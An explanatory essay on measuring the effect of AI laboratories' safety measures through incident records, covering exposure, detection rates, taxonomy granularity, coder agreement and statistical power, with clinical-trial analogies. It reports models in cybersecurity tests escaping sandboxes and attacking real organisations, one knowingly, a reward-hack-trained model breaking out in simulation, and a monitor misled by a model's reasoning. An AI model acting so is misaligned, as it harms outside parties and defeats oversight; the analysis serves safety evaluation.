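# Incident classification and measuring whether AI laboratories' safety measures work

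## What does it take to tell from incident records whether a safety measure works?

AI incident classification means sorting failures of AI systems, and of the people who run them, into defined categories so that people can count them, compare them and look for causes. AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, have begun to publish accounts of their own incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists evaluating safety mitigations as one use of such information. After a laboratory changes something to prevent errors, someone checks the records to see whether errors fell.

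Suppose a laboratory tests how well its models can hack. It runs the tests in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to have no internet connection, and finds that a few of them were connected. Staff then start verifying before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked its outside testers to do the same. The hypothetical laboratory recorded 30 incidents of all kinds in the quarter before it introduced the check and 30 in the quarter after.

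Perhaps the check does nothing. But the total could also stay at 30 because:

- the laboratory ran twice as many evaluations, each half as likely to go wrong;
- a new monitor went live in the same quarter and caught events that nobody would have noticed before;
- most of the 30 had nothing to do with open connections, so that even a perfect check would barely move the total (an effect known as dilution);
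- staff began to log harmless events that they used to ignore, or sorted the same events differently;
- newer models probe their surroundings harder, and without the check the total would have been 45;
- some of the 30 happened months earlier and only now came to light;
- the laboratory was unlucky. If the check cut the expected number from 30 to 24, and incidents occur independently, chance alone would still bring 30 or more in roughly one quarter out of eight.

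Most of these work in reverse too. A drop to 15 might mean fewer tests, or a monitor that someone switched off.

### The terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the people and organisation running it, caused harm or acted outside what anyone intended. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. These categories can overlap. A model that leaves its sandbox and touches nothing has acted outside what its operators intended, which makes the event an incident, but anyone who counts only harm would file it as a near miss. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harm events and near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Union's AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. A laboratory that switched from one definition to the other between two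 quarters would report a different total even if nothing else had changed.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether to count repeats of one failure as one incident or many. The choice matters a good deal when the numbers are small. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs, but these involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same organisation. The rate per 100,000 runs is about 2 if the laboratory counts incidents and about 4 if it counts the runs involved. Either method will do, as long as the laboratory uses it consistently.

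A taxonomy is a fixed set of defined categories for sorting incidents. Its granularity is how finely it divides them, which depends on the number of categories and the number of separate attributes that coders record for each incident, such as what went wrong, who was harmed, and how it came to light. For example, "network connection left open in a test environment" is a finer category than "security failure". Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether categories can cover every incident without overlap and still be fine enough to be informative.

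A safety measure is any change meant to reduce errors or the harm they do, such as a review step, an isolated test environment, a monitor or a change in training. What we can learn about a measure from a count of incidents depends on two quantities, exposure and the recorded share. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, such as evaluation runs or hours of work by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). The recorded share is the fraction of actual incidents that somebody detects and records.

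### What a recorded count is made of

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that a raw count mixes at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much the systems are in use, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. Written as an identity:

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × recorded share

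Only the true rate is relevant to whether the check works. Here are one quarter at the imaginary laboratory before the check and three possible quarters after it.

| Quarter | Runs | True rate | True incidents | Recorded share | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| After: check works, monitoring improves | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
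| After: check works, runs double | 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| After: check does nothing | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

In the second row, true incidents fall from 100 to 50 while the recorded share rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so the laboratory records 30 incidents both times. Someone who saw only the last column could not tell the three outcomes apart.

The rate ratio is the incident rate after the measure divided by the rate before it, so 0.5 means that the rate halved. It equals the ratio of the recorded counts divided by the ratio of the exposures and then by the ratio of the recorded shares. For the second row that is 1 ÷ 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. If the recorded share is the same in both quarters, whether 0.3 or 0.05, it cancels and need not be known. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more robust than absolute numbers. But the share has to stay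 constant, and labs tend to introduce several safety measures at once. In August 2026 Anthropic described a month in which it had introduced a real-time classifier to catch models probing their sandboxes, extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and paused some of its evaluations. Exposure fell for a time and the recorded share very probably rose, in the same period that the true rate was supposed to fall.

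Exposure is the easier of the two to correct for, at least inside a laboratory, which can log its own runs. Outsiders have to rely on guesswork even for this. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the harmful ones, in which the reply encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful fraction therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, a rate ratio of roughly 0.56, even though total harm increased. These figures show why the denominator matters, but they are rather weak evidence about chatbots, because the whole fall comes from OpenAI's published gradings of its own models' replies, which the researchers extended to every other company's product. Their own model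 gave only 58.6% weight to the interpretation that use had grown while harm per use had shrunk.

The same case shows how much the share of harms that gets recorded can change from one year to the next. For 2024, the researchers found two matching harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, but estimated that 2.4 million had occurred. For 2025, they found between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two entries that summarised a company statement and a survey of chatbot personas. The recorded number grew at least 5,000-fold, while the estimated true number grew by a factor of 1.7.

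The share of incidents that get recorded is hard to measure because the total includes incidents nobody found. In some fields outsiders can estimate it. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a record built from the monitors alone would have lacked more than a third of the known cases. Another way to estimate the share is to search twice and check what the first search missed. Anthropic's first search in July 2026 found three incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts (the step-by-step logs of what a model did), which contained a fourth incident, from January. The first search had therefore caught at most three-quarters of the incidents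 of that severity. A third and much wider scan, over about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic used its own Claude models to read the transcripts that the scan had flagged. In a separate test, one type of monitor missed the most worrying of the known incidents because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If two searches are prone to the same mistake, comparing them will not reveal it.

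The January incident happened in the first quarter but was discovered in the third, when the laboratory was tightening its controls. Filing it by date of discovery would count it against the third quarter instead of the first.

### Compared with what?

Even if the laboratory has corrected for exposure and recorded share, and knows the true rate in both quarters, it does not know the effect of the check. The effect is the difference between what happened in the second quarter and what would have happened in that quarter without the check. Nobody can observe this second outcome, the counterfactual. A before-and-after comparison uses the previous quarter as a substitute for it, which assumes that nothing else relevant changed.

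A before-and-after comparison assumes that the incident rate would have stayed the same without the safety measure, which is hard to believe in AI development. Suppose 1 in 100 runs led to an incident both before and after a laboratory added a check, but the laboratory had meanwhile moved to a more capable model that would have caused incidents in 1 in 50 runs without the check. The before-and-after ratio is 1.0, which makes the check look useless, although it actually halved the rate, a ratio of 0.5. The same error can make a measure look better than it is. Laboratories add controls after bad quarters, and a quarter that was unusually bad partly by chance will usually be followed by a better one even if nobody does anything.

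A comparison group from the same period is a better stand-in for what would have happened without the check. The laboratory could apply the check to a random half of its evaluations and compare the two halves, which would involve the same models and monitors over the same weeks. Few people would want to leave dangerous tests unchecked to get better statistics, but a laboratory that cannot introduce a check everywhere at once could at least choose at random which teams get it first.

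Researchers can sometimes create the missing "without" case on purpose. To measure the effect of screening its training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, the kind the screening is meant to remove. In simulated tests, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before that training and several public models all misbehaved less. This controlled comparison makes it credible that training on such environments leads to misbehavior. It cannot provide a rate ratio for real incidents, because the researchers chose all 80 environments for their flaws and another language model simulated everything the tested models interacted with.

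It can be almost obvious that a measure would have prevented a particular incident. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it is hard to see how they could have. But that claim applies only to environments that are actually sealed. A hurried staff check that missed one open connection in five would have a smaller effect.

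### Three kinds of failure in one incident

Those four incidents are also useful because they contained all three kinds of laboratory failure: a model behaves badly, a person makes an error, or the organisation has a weakness that lets the error through. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

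The person's error was in setting up the tests. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that the chief executive of Irregular, the company that ran the tests, attributed the events to human error and time pressure. Time pressure is more an organisational cause than a personal one. Anthropic also had weaknesses of its own, since it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. One of the models identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning and attacked it anyway.

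Each kind of failure corresponds to a different safety measure, and each measure is relevant to the same incident. A sealed network would have prevented it. A model that stopped at the first sign of a real target might have turned it into a near miss, and live monitoring could have cut it short. If the record allows only one cause, whoever fills it in decides which measure the incident counts for or against.

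That decision can also change later. In July 2026 Anthropic judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. In September, after re-running the models from points within the transcripts and examining their internal activity, it described the same behaviour as two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. The later view rests on much more evidence and is probably the better one. But in a table with a single column for the cause, the three incidents would have moved from "operations" to "model" even though what had happened was the same. When Britain's AI Security Institute investigated an incident in its own tests, it avoided this choice by treating the model's alignment as an additional dimension alongside the security of the evaluation (AISI, 2026). In an incident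 record, this means a separate yes-or-no entry for each kind of failure.

### Whether two coders agree

Separate entries still need people to fill them in, and Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Inter-rater agreement measures how often they do. Two coders label the same incidents independently, and someone compares the labels. The raw percentage of matches is misleading, because two people who labelled at random would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

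kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Two coders might judge whether an open network connection contributed to each of 40 incidents. Both say yes for 6 incidents and no for 28, while only coder A says yes for 4 and only coder B for 2. They therefore agree on 34 of 40, or 85%. Coder A said yes to 10 incidents (25%) and coder B to 8 (20%). If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the time and both say no 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the time, so they would agree 65% of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Most of the 85% came from the easy cases, the 28 incidents where both coders said no. They agreed on half of the 12 incidents that at least one of them placed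 in the category.

Those 12 are the ones that matter for judging the check. If A codes the quarter before the check and B codes the quarter after, the category can shrink from 10 incidents to 8 with no change in the incidents themselves, and the laboratory will report a rate ratio of 0.8.

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on almost every incident if the category is rare, as serious incidents usually are. If both coders say yes to one incident, each says yes to one other, and both say no to the remaining 37, they agree 95% of the time but kappa is only 0.47. With so few positive cases, a single different label can change kappa a lot, so the raw table should be reported with it. Two coders can also agree on a wrong label because they share a mistaken rule. Language models now do some of this coding, and the same agreement test applies to them. Mengesha and colleagues compared their automated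 coder with a human panel on two questions. It differed from the people about as much as they differed from one another, but there were so few data points that the researchers called the result a sanity check.

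## How does the detail of the categories change what can be measured?

A safety measure's target category is the set of incidents it could have prevented by the way it works. For a check that test environments have no internet connection, these are the incidents that begin with an open connection. Other incidents, such as leaked passwords and agents deleting the wrong files, should continue as before. Whether the check's effect is visible therefore depends on how well the taxonomy separates the target category from other incidents. The laboratory figures below are invented. Unless otherwise stated, exposure and the recorded share stay constant, so any distortion comes from the categories alone.

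### Dilution

Suppose a laboratory recorded N incidents before a measure, and a share f of them belonged to the target category. That makes fN target incidents and (1 − f)N others. If the measure multiplies the rate of target incidents by r, the laboratory should afterwards record rfN target incidents and the same (1 − f)N others. The new total divided by the old one is

broad rate ratio = rf + (1 − f) = 1 − f(1 − r)

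If a fifth of all incidents come from open connections and the check halves them, the ratio is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The total falls by only 10%, although the check has halved the incidents it targets. Even a perfect check would lower the total by only 20%.

When f is close to 1, a broad count understates the effect only slightly. Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who introduced hand disinfection at a Vienna maternity clinic, judged the results by all deaths among the mothers, although he knew that puerperal sepsis (childbed fever) did not cause every death. According to *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, his own figures imply that sepsis caused 92% of the deaths between September 1840 and September 1842. At that share, halving sepsis deaths would reduce total deaths to 0.54 of their previous level.

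Cancer screening is at the other extreme. *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Lei, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 randomised trials with 1.3 million participants. Among people who were not offered screening, the target cancer caused 3.5% of deaths in the bowel cancer trials and 25.6% in the lung cancer trials. A programme that cut deaths from the target cancer by 20% would therefore reduce all deaths by about 0.7% for bowel cancer and 5.1% for lung cancer. *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* (Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues, 2019) gives rate ratios from a large American trial of lung screening of 0.80 for deaths from lung cancer and 0.93 for all deaths.

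### How many incidents it takes

A fall of 10% is much harder to tell from chance than a fall of 50%. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the count in any period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Let the expected count be m before the measure and Rm after it, where R is the true rate ratio. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the two counts then has a variance of approximately

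1/m + 1/(Rm) = (1 + 1/R) ÷ m

and its standard error is the square root of that. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a change if the log ratio lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (its power), the true log ratio has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Setting the size of ln R equal to 2.80 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for m gives

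m = 7.85 × (1 + 1/R) ÷ (ln R)²

For the target category, R is 0.5, so m = 7.85 × 3 ÷ 0.480, or about 49. The laboratory needs 49 target incidents before the check, and as only one incident in five is a target, it will have recorded about 245 of all kinds by then. If it knows only the total, R is 0.9 and m = 7.85 × 2.11 ÷ 0.0111, or about 1,490. The same calculation for other shares:

| Target share of all incidents | Ratio in the total when the target halves | Incidents of all kinds needed beforehand, target counted separately | Incidents of all kinds needed beforehand, total only |
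|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 49 | 49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 98 | 221 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 245 | 1,490 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 490 | 6,120 |
| 5% | 0.975 | 980 | 24,800 |

Each time the target share halves, a laboratory needs twice as many records if it counts the target separately and roughly four times as many if it does not. At 30 incidents a quarter and a target share of 20%, it would need about two years of records on each side of the check if it counts the target separately, and more than twelve if it does not. Even two years is a long time to expect models and tests to stay comparable. These estimates are also too low when one fault sets off several incidents, because the counts then vary more than in a Poisson distribution.

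Screening trials also need more participants when they measure a broader category of deaths. In simulations by Heijnsdijk and colleagues, 2,000 high-risk people in each group were enough to show a fall in lung cancer deaths after 16 years. Showing a fall in deaths from all causes took at least 40,000 people in each group, and 600,000 for bowel cancer screening.

The effect of a very strong measure can be detected with far fewer incidents. Suppose the laboratory had six incidents of the type the check targets before introducing it and none after. If the check did nothing, each incident was equally likely to fall in either period, and the probability that all six would fall in the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Over the same periods, the total number of incidents might have fallen from 30 to 24, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

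### When a broader category works better

Medical researchers have argued for years about composite endpoints, which count several outcomes, such as death, stroke and heart attack, as one. According to *Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the usual argument for them is that counting more events increases precision and allows a trial to be smaller, cheaper and quicker.

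The argument is sound if the treatment affects all the parts. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* states that a composite helps when all or nearly all of its items respond, and may lose sensitivity when only some do. An AI laboratory could also meet this condition. If the connection check made staff more careful in general, and other incidents fell by a fifth while the target incidents halved, the total would fall to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 of its old level. Detecting that takes about 204 incidents of all kinds, fewer than the 245 needed when counting the target alone.

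That sum is the general form of the dilution formula. The rate ratio of a broad category is the average of the ratios of its parts, each weighted by its share of the incidents before the safety measure. In kidney trials, according to *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, a composite result may therefore mainly reflect the most frequent component, whatever its clinical importance. In the DREAM trial of the drug rosiglitazone, for example, the composite counted people who developed diabetes or died. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* notes that most of the events were cases of diabetes, which therefore accounted for most of the improvement. If a laboratory counts hundreds of harmless connection attempts together with three real break-ins, its result will mostly reflect the change in the number of attempts.

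A category can also be too narrow. Trials and impact studies of vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes some but not all pneumonia, have defined the outcome in several ways. One study covered in *Estimating the impact of pneumococcal conjugate vaccines on childhood pneumonia*, by Mackenzie and colleagues, found no significant fall in pneumonia diagnosed from symptoms but a 22–29% fall in pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. Another study in that review found a fall in both, so the broad definition does not always fail. An even narrower outcome is invasive pneumococcal disease, in which the bacterium gets into the blood or another normally sterile part of the body. But in a Gambian trial cited in *Effect of 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine on the incidence of radiologically-confirmed pneumonia*, the vaccine prevented 15 cases of X-ray-confirmed pneumonia for every two cases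 of invasive disease, so counting only invasive disease would have missed most of the benefit.

A narrow definition may also select the worst cases. *Use of Procalcitonin and C-Reactive Protein to Evaluate Vaccine Efficacy against Pneumonia* argues that X-rays alone understate a vaccine's efficacy because they pick up pneumonia from other causes, and that adding two blood markers of bacterial infection makes the outcome more specific. The paper acknowledges that the markers may instead have picked out more severe disease, against which the vaccine worked better. A laboratory that counts only confirmed break-ins through an open connection faces the same ambiguity. The ratio it measures may hold for severe incidents but not for milder ones.

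### Splitting too far

If the laboratory spreads its 30 incidents over 20 categories, each category contains one or two. The exact test used above cannot reach the 5% level for a category with fewer than six incidents across both periods, even if all of them happened before the check.

Drug regulators have a lot of experience with how the detail of categories affects measurement. Trial investigators write down side effects in their own words, and coders translate these into standard terms from a medical dictionary called MedDRA. Proestel, Popat and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* that if one investigator writes "insomnia" and another writes "trouble falling asleep", the coders may choose two different terms, and a table of individual terms would then understate how often the drug kept people awake. The US Food and Drug Administration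 (FDA), where most of the team worked, therefore created 104 standard groupings of terms. Each has a narrow version, with terms that make the condition very likely, and a broad version that adds terms that only suggest it.

The FDA team tested the groupings on 459 trials by checking whether each one was more common among patients taking drugs already known to cause that reaction. This was true of 93% of the narrow groupings and 94% of the broad ones. The test is fairly easy to pass, since a grouping with no connection to the drug would pass about half the time, but luck is unlikely to explain results above 90%.

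The FDA needed new groupings even though MedDRA already had a hierarchy, because a hierarchy has to put each term under a main branch. Lethargy is under nervous system disorders, listlessness under psychiatric disorders, and fatigue under general disorders. To collect the terms for abdominal pain from the hierarchy, an analyst would have to combine two groups that also contain hiccups and bad breath.

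A single deep tree of AI incidents would have the same problem. Recording each attribute as a separate yes-or-no entry avoids it and also leaves more incidents in each category. Suppose coders answer four questions about each of the 30 incidents: whether the environment had an open connection, whether the model recognised that its target was real, whether someone skipped a procedure, and whether an outside system suffered damage. A tree built from these questions would have 16 end points with about two incidents each, whereas separate entries allow all 30 incidents to be used for every question. HFACS, a scheme that began in aviation, similarly codes human and organisational causes at four levels.

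Separate attributes also have drawbacks. One incident can count under several of them, so the counts no longer add up to the total, and analysts who combine attributes will soon be back to one or two incidents per cell. Vague reports are hard to classify under any fine scheme. *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* grouped 3,057 terms for side effects at different levels of detail. The finer level had 607 groups but left out 633 terms, while a coarser one had only 156 groups and left out about 300.

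### Wrong labels

Fine distinctions also give coders more chances to make mistakes. Suppose that 20 of the 100 incidents before the check belong to the target category. Coders label 80% of those 20 correctly but mistakenly put 10% of the other incidents into the target category.

| Period | True target incidents | Correctly labelled as target | Others mislabelled as target | Recorded in the category |
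|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| After | 10 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The true ratio is 0.5, and the laboratory measures 16 ÷ 24 = 0.67.

The 8 false members cause this bias, because the check cannot reduce them. Without them, the category would have fallen from 16 to 8, which is the correct ratio. The missed target incidents make the count smaller but do not bias the ratio. This is dilution again, inside a supposedly narrow category: 16 of the 24 members are real target incidents, so f is two-thirds and the measured ratio is 1 − ⅔ × 0.5, or 0.67.

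Simulations of vaccine studies in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show the same asymmetry. When researchers missed some true cases equally in both groups but never counted a false one, the estimated odds ratio was off by a factor of at most 1.03. When 1% of people without the disease were counted as cases, the estimates shifted towards no effect by a factor of 1.08 to 1.38. False cases had the larger effect because healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones. A laboratory that sorts alerts from a monitor may have a similar problem. If 10 of 1,000 alerts are real target incidents and staff mislabel 1% of the other 990, about half the incidents they record are false, and halving the real incidents would reduce the recorded total by only about a quarter.

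*Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes studies that took Covid-19 hospital admissions from billing data, which included patients who were admitted for another reason and happened to test positive. Vaccination could not have prevented those admissions, so counting them made the vaccines look less effective. An incident record that lists every open connection, including those that played no part in the incident, would likewise make the check look less effective.

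Even a badly coded category can be much better than none. To detect a ratio of 0.67, the laboratory needs about 500 incidents of all kinds before the check, of which about 119 are labelled as target. That is twice as many as it would need with perfect labels, but only a third of the 1,490 it would need if it used only the total count.

Labelling errors reliably bias the estimate towards no effect only if coders make the same mistakes in both periods, which epidemiologists call non-differential misclassification. Even then there are exceptions, as the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* adds the condition that the labelling errors be independent of other errors.

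Staff who know about the check will probably code incidents differently after it is introduced. Suppose the check does nothing, but coders now believe that connections are closed and recognise only 60% of the target incidents instead of 80%. The category count falls from 16 + 8 = 24 to 12 + 8 = 20, and the check appears to have cut the rate by 17%.

Similar biases occur in studies of cancer screening. In a "sticky diagnosis", as Heijnsdijk and colleagues describe it, screening finds more cancers and doctors then attribute more deaths to them, which makes screening look worse. In "slippery linkage", deaths caused by screening or follow-up treatment are recorded under other causes, which makes screening look better. A laboratory that starts inspecting every connection will probably also find an open one in more incidents, whether or not the open connection contributed.

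One partial remedy is to have the same people code both periods in shuffled order, with the dates and any mention of the check removed. Another is arithmetic. If coders recognise a share s of target incidents and mislabel a share m of the others, then

true target incidents = (labelled incidents − m × all incidents) ÷ (s − m)

With the figures in the table, this gives (24 − 10) ÷ 0.7 = 20 before and (16 − 9) ÷ 0.7 = 10 after, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on m. An analyst who believed m was 15% instead of 10% would get a ratio of 0.28 and conclude that the laboratory's check works much better than it does. The reanalysis of the deaths Semmelweis recorded had a similar limit. When the researchers assumed that fewer than 91% of the other outcomes were labelled correctly, the corrected numbers of deaths were zero or negative.

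### Many categories, many tests

A laboratory with 19 categories might test each one to see which improved. If the check had no effect and the categories are independent, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of showing no significant change. The chance that all 19 show none is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 62%. Some false findings would be apparent rises, but the chance of at least one false fall, which somebody could mistake for a success, is about 38%. These figures assume that each category contains a reasonable number of incidents, since very sparse categories rarely produce a significant result.

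The oldest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) shows how this reduces the number of findings, using data from a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants. Uncorrected tests found an effect at seven of the programme's eight sites, but only five remained after the Bonferroni correction. Six remained after a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. In the laboratory, the Bonferroni correction for 19 categories would raise the number of target incidents needed from 49 to about 93.

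Naming the target category before looking at the results avoids this problem, because then there is only one main test. Mengesha and colleagues offer a question format that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count, and over what period. For the connection check, the question might be how many evaluation runs in supposedly sealed environments reach an outside system through an open connection each quarter. They also suggest that if few incidents match all parts of a question but many match some of them, the question probably needs a broader definition.

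The definition should have coders record what happened, not judge whether the check would have helped. The FDA's grouping for pancreatitis includes cases attributed to alcohol, partly because an investigator who knows that a patient drinks may blame alcohol for pancreatitis that the drug caused. "The environment had an open connection and the model used it" is a safer rule than "the check would have prevented this", because coders using the second rule may excuse the check by deciding that it could not have helped.

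A laboratory that names a category in advance may choose the wrong one because it misunderstands how its safety measure works. For example, a check might work mainly by slowing people down, and most of its effect might be in a category that nobody named. Looking through the other categories is still worthwhile, as long as the laboratory treats what it finds as a hypothesis and tests it on later incidents.

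### Errors that move elsewhere

Sometimes the count in a narrow category falls because of displacement, in which a safety measure lowers one type of error and raises another. A model that finds the connection closed may look for login details to a neighbouring system instead, and staff who spend an hour on the new check may skip another one. Suppose incidents with open connections fall from 20 to 10 while incidents with stolen login details rise from 15 to 25. Anyone who counts only the incidents with open connections will report that the check halved the rate, although the total number of incidents has not changed.

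A total count would show that something was wrong here, but not what. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* gives the example of a sedating drug that reduces pain and improves sleep but makes it harder to function during the day. A composite of all three outcomes could still look fine. The paper therefore recommends reporting each component alongside the composite, and deciding in advance how to handle multiple tests if anyone will draw conclusions from the components.

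Displacement is one of the main issues in a long dispute about cancer screening. Prasad (2013), in *Powering cancer screening for overall mortality*, objected that researchers assume screening saves lives overall when they see fewer deaths from the target cancer and no obvious rise in other deaths. If screening saves people from the target cancer without extending their lives, deaths from other causes must rise. Lei and colleagues responded to a more recent version of this criticism by comparing those deaths in screened and unscreened groups. They were 0.2% higher in the screened group (95% confidence interval −0.5% to 0.9%).

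This is convincing for lung cancer, because a 20% cut in lung cancer deaths would lower all deaths by about 5%, far more than any plausible rise in deaths from other causes. It is less convincing for bowel cancer, where the expected gain is only 0.7% of all deaths and a 0.9% rise in other deaths would cancel it. Lei and colleagues conclude that screening very probably saves lives, and their data show no sign of a rise that large. But even with 1.3 million participants, the data do not quite rule out Prasad's worry for bowel cancer.

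A laboratory with a few hundred incidents would find such a shift much harder to detect. If the check moved 10 incidents into a group of 80 others, the group would grow by 12.5%, and the laboratory would need about 1,070 such incidents beforehand to detect the increase. It would do better to decide in advance where errors are likely to go. If stolen login details are the obvious alternative route, a rise from 15 to 25 is a ratio of 1.67, and about 48 incidents in that category would be enough to detect it.

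Even then, the numbers alone are not enough to prove displacement. The two categories would have changed in the same way if coders had merely started to label 10 of the same events as stolen login details. Ruling that out requires rereading the incidents.

### When the categories change

A taxonomy for a fast-moving technology goes out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorts incidents by technical method. If its designers had finished it before the invention of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, most current incidents would now count as "other". Revising the scheme fixes that, but the new counts can no longer be compared with those from earlier years.

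Suppose a laboratory records 20 security failures a quarter and then adds a category for models that escape their test environment. If eight of the 20 belong in the new category, the count of security failures drops to 12, even though the incidents are the same. The analyst can correct for this by adding the two categories together. But if the revision moves the boundaries between several categories at once, adding categories together will not restore the old ones. The laboratory could then classify one period's incidents under both versions and work out what proportion moved between categories, but those proportions may not hold for periods with a different mix of incidents.

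A more reliable method is to keep a full description of each incident and recode every incident when the categories change. In drug trials, the investigator's original wording, such as "painful right hip" or "hip pain w walking", stays linked to the standard term that coders chose, so analysts can regroup the reports later. For an AI incident, the equivalent would be a narrative, the transcript, the configuration of the environment and a note of which safeguards were running.

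Recoding earlier incidents cannot recover details that staff did not record. If they had no reason to record whether the connection was open until a check for it was introduced, the data for earlier quarters will contain too few of the incidents the check targets, and the check will look less effective than it is. Detailed logs also raise privacy problems when they include users' data, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover identities even from pseudonymised records. It is also not settled how much of a report should be free text and how much should be fixed fields.

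### Borrowing from related categories

Analysts can compromise between one broad count and many sparse ones. DuMouchel (2012), in *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues*, proposed a way to do this for what he called "the problem of uncertain granularity of analysis". His data came from eight drug studies with 5,752 patients and covered ten side effects related to dehydration or kidney function. The data were plentiful for some side effects, such as thirst, which 543 patients on the drug and 66 in the comparison group reported. They were very thin for others, such as anuria (a failure to produce urine), which eight patients on the drug and none in the comparison group had. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio for anuria ran from 1.0 to 295.

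DuMouchel used a hierarchical model, which assumes that the effects in related categories differ but cluster around a typical value. The model estimates the typical value and the spread from the data, then moves each category's estimate towards the typical value. The less data a category has, the further its estimate moves. Gelman and colleagues call this partial pooling, which lies between complete pooling (one effect for everything) and no pooling (estimating each category separately). In the drug studies, the typical odds ratio was about 4.4. The estimate for anuria fell a long way but became much more precise, so the evidence of harm was stronger than when DuMouchel analysed anuria on its own.

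Suppose the laboratory divides open-connection incidents into four types, all of which the check could prevent. For each type, the analyst takes the log of the rate ratio and its variance v, which is 1 ÷ (count before) + 1 ÷ (count after). If the true log ratios have a standard deviation of τ around the typical value, the pooled estimate gives a weight of τ² ÷ (τ² + v) to the type's own data and the rest to the typical value. The table assumes τ = 0.3, so about two-thirds of the true ratios lie within a factor of 1.35 of the typical one. With this τ, the typical ratio is 0.56.

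| Type of open connection | Before | After | Own ratio | Weight on own data | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port left open | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.53 |
| Proxy set up wrongly | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.58 |
| Leak through name lookups | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 13% | 0.51 |
| Machine shared with a connected system | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 17% | 0.64 |

The fall from 8 to 2 and the rise from 4 to 5 both rest on very few incidents, so pooling moves them most of the way to the typical value. Viewed alone, they could be mistaken for a major success and a failure. Gelman and colleagues argue that pooling largely removes the need for corrections such as Bonferroni's, because extreme results from sparse categories no longer stand out so easily.

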